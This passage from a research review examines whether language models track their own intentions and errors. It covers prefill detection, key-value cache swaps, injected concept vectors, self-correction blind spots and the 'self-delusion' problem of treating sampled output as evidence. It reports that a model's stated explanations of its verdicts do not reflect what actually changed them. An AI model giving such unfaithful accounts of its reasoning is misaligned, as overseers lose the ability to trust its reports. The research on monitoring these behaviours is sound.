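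The base and instruct models generated 50 answers to each open prompt at a temperature of 1. In all eight domains, the instruct model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model and gave its most common topic more often. So the prompt had largely determined the topic before the model wrote anything. This doesn't show that the network stores the topic in advance, since a model could be just as predictable if it chose the topic only when it reached the word for it.

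To see what happens when an answer departs from the model's plan, Asvin G. and Lindsey took the first few words of its answer to a specific prompt, such as "Haggis is" for "Describe haggis". They supplied these words as a prefilled response both to that prompt and to an open one, such as "Think of a food". The words match what the model would have written after the specific prompt, but usually conflict with its choice after the open one. The instruct model then continued the answer ten times in each condition, and its average entropy from token 6 to token 300 was higher after the open prompt in every domain. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the plotted results and the abstract both support this one.) The base model showed the reverse. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that it had no firm plan to contradict, so the opening words just narrowed down what could follow.

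The rise in entropy might come from the form of the opening words, but not from an unfamiliar style, because the model had written them itself. Someone asked to think of a food would normally first announce a choice, so "Haggis is" would be an abrupt start even for a model that had already chosen haggis. A better comparison would keep the open prompt and the model's usual opening phrase, and change only the food named at the end of that phrase.

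### Swapping the stored question

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly whether its answers contained prefilled text. They told the model in a system prompt that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the user's question, check its answer for signs of prefilling, and end with "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

The experimenters then changed the key-value cache without changing any of the text. They replaced the keys and values at the tokens of the user's question with those computed from the other prompt in the pair. They did this in two situations:

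- **Creating a false alarm.** The model answered "Think of a food" freely and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. When the experimenters swapped in the cache from "Describe haggis", the verdict changed to "prefilled". This worked in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to begin the swap, and in five of the eight when the swap began at the first generated token.
- **Removing a correct alarm.** The experimenters prefilled the answer to "Think of a food" with text about haggis. In the five domains where the model reliably noticed short prefilled openings, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between .56 and .99. After they swapped in the cache from "Describe haggis", the probability fell below .01 in four domains and to .16 for chemical elements.

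The swap worked even when the experimenters made it after the answer was complete, just as the model was about to analyse it. The columns above the answer were already fixed by then, so they couldn't contain a comparison with the newly inserted states. The comparison that decides the verdict must therefore take place when the model begins its analysis, perhaps hundreds of tokens after the prefilled words.

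The check also seems to bypass the surprise representation discussed in the previous section. The swap changes what later positions receive through attention. Asvin G. and Lindsey split this change into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict as it was before the swap, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. A network could therefore react to an unlikely token as it arrives and later use a different process to judge whether the token belonged in its answer. The result applies only to the directions they had identified, so a surprise signal elsewhere in the network could still contribute.

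The model's explanations of its verdicts tended to be about style, as the system prompt had encouraged. In one transcript, the explanation was that the opening of its answer about the colour blue was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But the swap didn't change any words in the answer, so style can't have changed the verdict, and the model's explanations are a poor guide to how it reached its conclusion.

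A more serious difficulty is that the new cache came from a different question. The stored states for "Describe haggis" contain the user's question as well as any plan for the answer. An answer about haggis fits that question and an answer about pizza does not, so the model could reach all the observed verdicts by comparing its answer with the question in the cache, without using a plan.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could find two wordings of the open question that lead the model to choose different foods, then swap the caches between them. The request would stay the same while the planned food changed. If the verdict still switched, the switch would be much harder to explain without a cached intention.

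### Stored states that leave no trace in the text

Both sets of experiments depend on the assumption that later positions can get information from stored states that they could not get from the text alone. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first user message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, kept the cache, and asked in a second user message whether the model detected an injected thought.

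The text gave no sign of whether a vector had been injected, and the vector was no longer active when the question was asked, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. When the first message also included a document explaining how cached states carry information forward and arguing that models can introspect, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%.

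A general tendency to answer "yes" doesn't explain this, because the injection moved answers to simple factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. But it moved answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, so the effect wasn't confined to questions about injection.

The cache also carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read its choice from a layer near the top of the network. With the most effective prompt, this choice was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, it gave 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept.

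These results make it much more plausible that a later position could read a cached intention, but they don't involve comparing an intention with an output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected concept might persist in the cache and affect the answer without any process that recognises it as an earlier state.

Wording strongly affected the results. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model's accuracy was between 68% and 84%, depending on the accompanying document. The document that helped Qwen-32B so much lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

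A denial can also hide information that the network has. In Qwen-32B, the signal for "yes" was strongest around layers 58 to 62 and then weakened sharply before the output. Training may partly explain this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Macar and colleagues (2026) on Gemma3-27B, in which removing directions associated with refusal raised the detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

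### How often do models notice?

A random word such as "bread" is easy for a model to notice, because almost any random word would be out of place. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead used harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie or blockbuster games. They had GPT-5 write the questions, removed duplicates, and put the remaining 1,527 to each model in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

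The researchers then planted text in the model's turn that argued for one of the two options. This text was the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete answer from an earlier turn. In the main test, the model itself had written the text when instructed to argue for that option. The researchers then asked the model whether anyone had inserted any of its previous content, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

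Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of planted text that went against its usual preference, depending on where the text appeared. It never flagged its own untouched answers as planted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on planted and genuine text, was therefore between 55% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash did better than chance. The other four models tested almost never reported planted text.

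Opus 4.5 did better than these figures when it could reason before answering, and its balanced accuracy on planted reasoning that opposed its preference reached 96%. But its explanations point to a flaw in the test. In 97% of the cases where it detected planted reasoning, it cited unusual structure, mostly the visible marker that opened the reasoning. Opus rarely writes such a marker when it answers a casual question, so a model can detect it without using any information about what it had planned to say.

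Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference, which they call resistance. Opus 4.5 resisted in 49% of cases when planted reasoning opposed its preference. Noticing planted text and resisting it were almost uncorrelated across models and conditions (r = 0.08). After a planted opening to its answer, for example, Opus reported the text but still followed its argument in 28% of cases. In other cases, it returned to its usual choice and then said all the text was its own.

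To find out which cues mattered, the researchers had other models reword the planted text while keeping its argument. The table gives odds ratios, the factors by which a change multiplies the odds of an outcome. For instance, an odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%.

| Model | Effect of another model's wording on detection | Effect of an opposing preference on detection | Effect of an opposing preference on resistance |
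|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 (not significant) | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

Style mainly affected whether the Claude models reported the text, and preference mainly affected whether they followed it. Another model's wording had only small and inconsistent effects on resistance. In Gemini 3 Flash, preference affected both reporting and following, and style had no apparent effect.

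Neither cue requires a cached intention. A model that reliably prefers indie games can reach that answer again from the question, whatever it had stored before the planted text. A model can also recognise unfamiliar wording just by reading it. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had models modify parts of 36,000 stories, then asked whichever of six frontier models had written each story which part had changed. The original writers did better than chance, but their accuracy varied considerably with the model that had made the change. This suggests that style was an important cue, and a model can evaluate a finished story without any stored plan for it.

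In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and tested whether 14 models could tell the replaced turns from the original ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, ranking a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

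When a system prompt told Opus 4.5 that some of its turns might contain inserted text, its detection rate rose by 24 to 28 percentage points, and it resisted opposing text more often. However, when its earlier answers were genuine, the warning also raised the rate at which it abandoned its own stated position from 1% to 12%.

### Is the model noticing its own states, or just something odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some apparent introspection is only a response to unusual input. They re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and another test by Lindsey, who asked models whether they detected an injected thought. In that test, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Singh and colleagues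 did not re-examine the test with the prefilled word or the cache swaps.

For the injected-thought test, the researchers added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not intervene on its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B could often distinguish an injection from no intervention, much as Claude had, but they also reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Even when given a separate option for changes to the text, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. They may therefore have detected something odd without identifying their activations as the source.

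In the label tests, the labels could be predicted without access to the model's deeper layers. For one set, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences by the activations they produced in a model, then asked the model to predict the resulting groups. A simple classifier that saw only the network's input vectors did about as well. When Singh and colleagues built labels from randomly assigned categories, which removed the link to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

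The finding about odd input doesn't easily apply to the prefilled word. A "bread" vector is an anomaly in a sentence about a clock, so a model that merely detected anomalies should have been at least as likely to call the word an accident with the vector as without it. Opus 4.1 became less likely to do so, and the match between the vector and the word mattered. Swapping the cache could likewise stop the model from flagging a word as well as cause it to flag one. As in the label tests, however, the model may be judging how well an answer fits the prompt, here through altered states.

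Singh and colleagues also object more generally that every task a language model performs uses its hidden states, and that nobody calls it introspection when a model uses them to classify a film review as positive. On their view, introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that represents the one performing the task, and behaviour alone can't show that there is one. This objection applies to the prefilled word, and Lindsey says the experiments do not directly demonstrate such a process.

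An error comparison doesn't need to meet that standard, since ordinary attention could do this without a second process. Suppose an experimenter told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with bread, then prefilled "bread" and asked whether the word was an accident. The model would probably accept the word, just as it did with the vector. It might be unable to tell whether its intention came from an instruction or an injection, but the word would still match what it had been about to say.

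## Do models treat mistakes in their own output like mistakes in supplied text?

Many language models correct a false statement in a user's message but leave the same statement uncorrected in their own turn. In most of the experiments, researchers inserted the mistake in both places, so the difference comes from whose turn the text appears in, not who produced it. Models correct few of the mistakes they make themselves, even when those mistakes appear in a user's message.

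In these experiments, a mistake is a false statement or a wrong step in a calculation, which the model does not necessarily give a low probability. A model that corrects "1 + 1 = 3" may be using only the arithmetic it learned in training, whatever probability it gave the 3.

### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models the same wrong answer either in a prefilled response or in the user's message. In Tsui's example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. When the prefilled response began "The answer is 3," the model ended its turn without correcting the error. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model told the user that the answer was 2.

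The test used three datasets. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with obviously wrong answers. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems, with reasoning errors that GPT-4.1 inserted. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering, and counted how often each one reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

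1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

The blind spot is 0% if a model recovers equally often from errors in the user's turn and in its own, and 100% if it never recovers from errors in its own. On GSM8K-SC, for example, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors in the user's turn and 1.9% of those in its own, a blind spot of 97%. The average over all models and datasets was 64.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, two commercial models that allowed prefilled responses, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

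The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models. In the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

| Dataset | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct the error. But every answer in these datasets was wrong, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

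"Wait" also keeps the turn from ending at the wrong answer. This matters because a model can stop after "The answer is 3." in its own turn, as it normally would after a complete answer, but has to write a reply when the same text is in a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this difference from the difference in attribution, and limits the claims to conversational role.

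Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data. In five common datasets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, almost none of them mathematical, reduced its blind spot by 76%. A small part of this reduction comes from the formula, because the model also became worse at correcting errors in the user's turn on two of the three datasets. But its accuracy on GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn rose from 2% to 36%, so most of the improvement is real.

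Tsui also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui recorded the residual stream at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's turn, and averaged the differences to get a "conversational-role direction". Subtracting this direction at layer 13 made the model's state at its own error more like its state at a user's error. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 2% to 26%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Subtracting the conversational-role direction also helped on the other datasets, although the effect was unclear for Qwen on SCLI5. Adding "Wait" barely moved the states along this direction, so "Wait" seems to work in a different way.

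### Attribution and origin

In Tsui's main test, both versions of the error are supplied text. The test varies attribution (whose turn the error appears in) but not origin (who produced it). By the identity argument, the version in the model's turn is equivalent to one where the model generated the same words in the same context. However, a model that knows what 1 + 1 is would almost never generate "The answer is 3," so the test's errors differ from the ones the model does generate.

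Tsui therefore also tested three models on mistakes they had actually made, mostly in maths. When these mistakes were in the user's message, the models reached the right answer between 4.3% and 10.8% of the time, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

These figures are hard to compare with the 64.5% blind spot, which is calculated from two accuracies. Tsui selected mistakes that the models had left uncorrected, so accuracy on them in the model's own turn was zero by construction. The formula would therefore give a blind spot of 100% for any model that corrected even one of them in the user's turn. A model that also fails to correct a mistake in the user's turn may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of mistakes the models had the knowledge to catch.

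When the errors were in the user's turn, models recovered from between 62% and 91% of the planted errors in the main test, but from at most 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves. Both kinds of error were attributed to the user, so the gap must come from the mistakes and the problems they occurred in. Models can often solve the problems that contain planted errors, whereas a mistake of their own is a sign that the problem was difficult for them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that the stronger model's remaining errors were "deeper" and so harder to fix.

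Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, came closer to varying only where a mistake came from. They fine-tuned three small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, a program had planted mistakes, each followed by a note that the step was wrong and then the correct step. The researchers then gave the models partial solutions that ended in a mistake. Some of these mistakes came from the same program, and others came from a model trained the same way but without planted mistakes.

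Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the program's Sudoku mistakes but only 8% of its sibling's. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the program's mistakes but only 20% of its sibling's. The models probably didn't miss their siblings' mistakes just because they had never seen similar ones. On multiplication, the program could reproduce at least 95% of the siblings' mistakes exactly if it had 10,000 tries at each one.

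Surprise might explain the difference. A planted mistake is usually a step that the model wouldn't have written, but the sibling's mistakes were steps to which a very similar model assigned high probability. In training, the models may have learned to report a mistake whenever a step was improbable enough. That rule would miss the mistakes they were likely to make. Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The sibling's mistakes were also supplied text, since the models being tested didn't write them.

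### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

A model that doesn't correct a mistake may also become more likely to make others. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

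Almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly, but their accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the conversation. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

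Larger models were more accurate over many turns but no less affected by earlier mistakes. With a correct history, models of over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that didn't reason.

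Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to continue text will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Their experiment shows that the number of mistakes matters. But the artificial answers were again supplied text and always appeared in the model's turn, so the experiment doesn't show whether it matters who made the mistakes or whose turn they appear in.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of mistakes in the user's turns and in the model's. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given problems about geometric shapes, with a wrong answer either suggested by the user or attributed to the model in its earlier turns. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the wrong answer came from the user and 37% when it was attributed to the model. On coding problems, accuracy fell by 45% and 36%, respectively. Attribution mattered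 more for controversial opinions, where the models switched sides in 28% of responses if the opposite view appeared in their own earlier turns and in 18% if the user expressed it.

The difference on the shape problems is much smaller than Tsui's blind spot. One likely reason is that Nam and colleagues asked the question again, so the model had to start a new answer in both conditions and couldn't stop after the mistake.

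A test of reviewing gave a similar result. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The model then looked for errors, either in the session that had produced the work or in a new one. On F1, which rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms, the new session scored 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. A first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new session, but Song withdrew this claim after excluding a run whose records couldn't be verified.

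An earlier answer doesn't have to be wrong to influence later ones. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn as the answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. In 22 open-weight models, the first answer shifted the second. Removing one direction from the residual stream over a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed the way later positions used this direction, so a model's later answers don't always move towards its earlier ones. Self-conditioning may be partly a general response to earlier answers, whether right or wrong.

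Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used histories that Qwen3-8B had generated itself. The model processed a long series of records, numbering each one, and made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's earlier output, changing 101 to 111, for example. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

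### From a mismatch to a correction

Qwen almost certainly would not have written 111 itself, because the software always chose the most likely token and the model never misnumbered a record on its own. The altered number must therefore have had a high surprise value, which an outside observer could calculate and the network may also have represented internally. But the model continued with 112, and its behaviour gave no sign that it had detected the change.

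To correct a mistake after registering a mismatch, a model has to treat the mismatch as a sign that something is false, work out the right answer, and write that answer instead of stopping or continuing the pattern. It can fail at any of these stages. When the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment flagged a mistake but didn't correct it, they nearly always repeated the same wrong step.

Recognising a mistake doesn't always remove its influence either. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with wrong draft solutions and told them to check the drafts first. On ten hard problems from a maths competition, one wrong draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. Even when the model correctly judged the draft wrong, its accuracy was only 29%. GPT-5 lost less than one percentage point on the same problems, and OpenReasoning-Nemotron models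 largely recovered once they had recognised the mistake.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the Qwen3 models that overcame earlier mistakes by reasoning. Those models could ignore their earlier answers, but the prompts from Cheng and colleagues made the models examine the incorrect draft.

A model can also recover from a mistake without mentioning it. In a test described in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers planted an error in a model's reasoning and had the model continue. The model corrected the error openly in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without a correction in 45%. In the other 28%, the error led to a wrong answer. Counting only open corrections would miss most of the recoveries.

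*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports even more silent recovery in three DeepSeek-R1 models. The researchers planted arithmetic errors in the models' reasoning on school maths problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was correct. Some recovery remained when the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, which suggests that the models weren't just solving the problem again in the final answer. The models' activations also differed between runs with and without a planted error, and shifting the activations along this difference made the models better at finding mistakes.

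Silent recovery was much rarer when the models had made the mistakes themselves. In figures from Phan and colleagues, when a model's reasoning had gone wrong on its own, the final answer was right only about 7% to 11% of the time. As in Tsui's test, these problems were probably harder for the models, so the gap doesn't show that the networks register their own mistakes less well.

Tsui's two versions of "The answer is 3." could help show whether a model fails to register a mismatch or registers it but fails to correct it. An experimenter could measure the internal surprise states described earlier at the "3" in each version and compare them with the probability the model had given that token. If the states reflected the mismatch equally well in both turns, the blind spot would have to arise later, when the network uses that information to generate the next tokens.

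## Should a model treat its own output as evidence?

A model shouldn't become more confident in a guess because it has written the guess down, but it should if the same words came from someone who knows the fact. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues argue that the correct update depends on who produced the text, and that a model trained only to predict will often get it wrong. They call this error self-delusion and illustrate it with a fast-food chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, then keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has said the restaurant serves tacos.

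### The prize and the frog

The paper's main example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which list the box opened and its contents, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Write θ for the box with the prize, a for the box opened and o for its contents. The probability of a whole game is

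P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Here P(θ) is 1/2 for each box. P(a | θ) is 1 if the expert opens the prize box and 0 otherwise. The last term represents the fact that the prize box contains the prize and the other box contains the frog.

As long as the model only observes the expert, its predictions are correct. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 until the expert opens one, and then predicts a prize with certainty.

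Now the model has to play. It hasn't been told where the prize is, so it samples from its prediction of what the expert would do, and the sample is box 1. It could update on this choice in two ways.

Conditioning treats the choice as an observation and applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and it would have done the same for box 2 if it had chosen that box. It will find the prize only half the time.

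Intervening, written do(a), treats the choice as set from outside, cutting its usual link with θ. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's didn't. The probability of choosing box 1 is therefore some number q wherever the prize is, and q cancels:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × q) / (1/2 × q + 1/2 × q) = 1/2.

The probability of finding the prize is also 1/2, which is correct.

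Once the model has seen inside the box, the two updates are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

They differ only in P(a | θ), the likelihood of the action, which drops out when the model intervenes. The action stays in the last term because finding a frog in box 1 is different evidence from finding one in box 2. A model that intervenes still takes its choice into account but doesn't treat it as evidence of where the prize was.

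Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. If it treats its choice as an intervention, it correctly infers that the prize is in box 2. If it conditions on the choice instead, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and so no answer, because the choice has already ruled out box 2 and the frog rules out box 1.

### Right on average, wrong in every run

The model chooses each box half the time, so the average probability it assigns to the prize being in box 1 after conditioning on its choice is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. This is the same as before it chose, as the martingale property requires. But in every run, the model assigns probability 1 to the box it chose, with no evidence that the prize is there.

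The model's forecast of winning also passes this test. It is 1 before the choice, since the expert always wins, and stays 1 afterwards, although the model wins half its games. The test checks only whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, so a model can pass it and still be wrong about the world.

The earlier coin predictor made the same mistake when it updated on a toss it had only sampled from its own forecast. If it had treated the sample as an intervention, the forecast would have stayed at .176.

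### How losing can increase confidence

Because experts are rarely perfect and evidence is rarely clear, Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Its beliefs change as follows:

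| | Probability that arm 3 is best | Probability for each other arm |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | .20 | .20 |
| Conditioning, after choosing arm 3 | .60 | .10 |
| Conditioning, after losing | .33 | .17 |
| Intervening, after choosing arm 3 | .20 | .20 |
| Intervening, after losing | .08 | .23 |

If the model conditions on its own choice of arm 3, it assigns that arm a higher probability of being best after a loss than it did at the start. The choice multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 6, and the loss divides them by only 3. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds that the pulled arm is best, and each winning pull multiplies them by 18.

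Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With conditioning, two of the three settled on a wrong arm. One of these pulled that arm 19 times, though it paid out only 5 times. With intervening, all three runs ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

### When the distinction makes no difference

Self-delusion requires a confounder, a hidden cause that affects both the action and what follows it, such as the position of the prize in the first example. If the context shows where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, because the model's choice adds no information. They also agree if the expert chose boxes at random, since P(a | θ) would then be the same for both boxes and would cancel. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small whenever the context reveals most of what the expert knew. For example, a chatbot's own remark about cheeseburgers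 adds little information if the full menu is already in its prompt.

It also matters whether the model's output determines the fact in question. If someone put the prize in whichever box the model named, the model would be right to be certain the prize was there. Much of what a language model writes is like this. Once it has called the heroine of a story Ada, her name is Ada, and once it has named a variable in a program, later lines should use that name.

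Supplied tokens can properly correct a model's beliefs about facts that its own words don't create, if whoever chose the tokens knew something the model didn't. Self-generated tokens can do so only through their effects, as when the model opens a box and sees a frog, or runs a program and reads the error message. The model receives both observations as supplied text. But supplied text isn't always informative. A model learns no more about the world from a random word that an experimenter puts in a prefilled response than from a random word chosen by the sampler.

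This conclusion assumes that the model has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. A real transformer can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If it multiplies 17 by 24 step by step and writes 408, later columns can use a result that they might not have been able to compute themselves. The 408 is good evidence of the product because the calculation that produced it usually gives the right answer. A guess at a forgotten name does not come from such a calculation, and the part of a token choice due to random sampling is never evidence about the world.

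### Why prediction doesn't teach the distinction

By the identity argument, a standard transformer makes the same prediction after "opens box 1" whether the expert or the model chose the box. But the probability of a prize should be 1 if the expert chose and 1/2 if the model did. The prediction can't be correct in both cases unless something else in the text shows who chose. Training on the expert's games pushes the prediction toward 1, and training on more of them only pushes it closer.

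This makes self-delusion different from exposure bias, in which a model trained on human text makes small errors when it generates and then has to continue from text unlike its training data. A perfect predictor wouldn't have exposure bias, but it would still be deluded about the boxes. Esanu, in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, argues that training on human feedback reduces exposure bias without explicitly dealing with confounding. Esanu also asks whether language models might become solipsistic, drifting further from the world as they take their own text for fact. The slot-machine game shows how this could happen even with feedback, if the feedback is too weak to outweigh the false evidence from the model's own choices.

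To distinguish its own output from supplied text, a model would need to treat a token it chose and the same token from someone else as two different symbols. Role markers in a chat could signal the difference, but only if training gave them that meaning. In a transcript of a doctor talking to a patient, markers identify the doctor's turns, and those turns are still evidence of what the doctor knows. A model that discounted everything in its own turn would wrongly ignore a response prefilled by an expert. The cues that let some models recognise their own text could help, but they are imperfect too.

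Ortega and colleagues compare treating output as an intervention to a mechanism in the brain. When the motor system sends a command to a muscle, it also sends an internal copy, the efference copy, to the sensory system. An animal can then discount sensations that it caused itself, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. A standard transformer has no obvious equivalent. Because the sampler chooses each token, the network has no specific command to copy. A cached intention comes closest, but it can't show whether a word came from the model or from supplied text.

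### What training on its own output adds

Ortega and colleagues propose to solve this problem with a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert will do and then samples its own action, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done, and the training program calculates the loss by comparing the model's prediction with the expert's action. Over many games, the model's past actions carry no information about the hidden facts beyond what it had already observed, so the model learns not to draw conclusions from them. The method needs an expert present during training. Recorded games can't replace the expert, because the model may choose an action that the expert didn't take, and the record doesn't contain what would have happened next.

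In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches, then had it play without an expert. The correct settings for the first ten switches were the same in every game, while those for the last five changed. The experts knew the full code, so every switch they flipped ended up in the right position. When the model played, it guessed the last five settings and then predicted that the lock would open.

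The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the unsuccessful ones labelled as failures. The gap between its forecasts of success and the true probabilities, measured by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training taught the model to treat its guesses as uncertain, but couldn't give it any information about the code.

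Records of an expert who learns by experiment can be less misleading than those of the all-knowing expert. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained an agent to imitate an expert who began each game without knowing how five variables affected one another. The expert changed each variable in turn, then used the results to maximise one of them. In training, variable D never affected variable E. When the researchers tested the agent on systems where D strongly influenced E, it discovered the link by experiment and earned close to the maximum reward.

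This is consistent with the argument about the boxes, because the expert's experiments followed a routine that didn't depend on the hidden facts. P(a | θ) therefore cancels, and conditioning does no harm. Human writing contains both confident statements from people who know and accounts of people finding out. Lampinen and colleagues accept that confounding is still a problem for models that learn only from records, and expect training through interaction to help.

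### Do language models over-trust their own answers?

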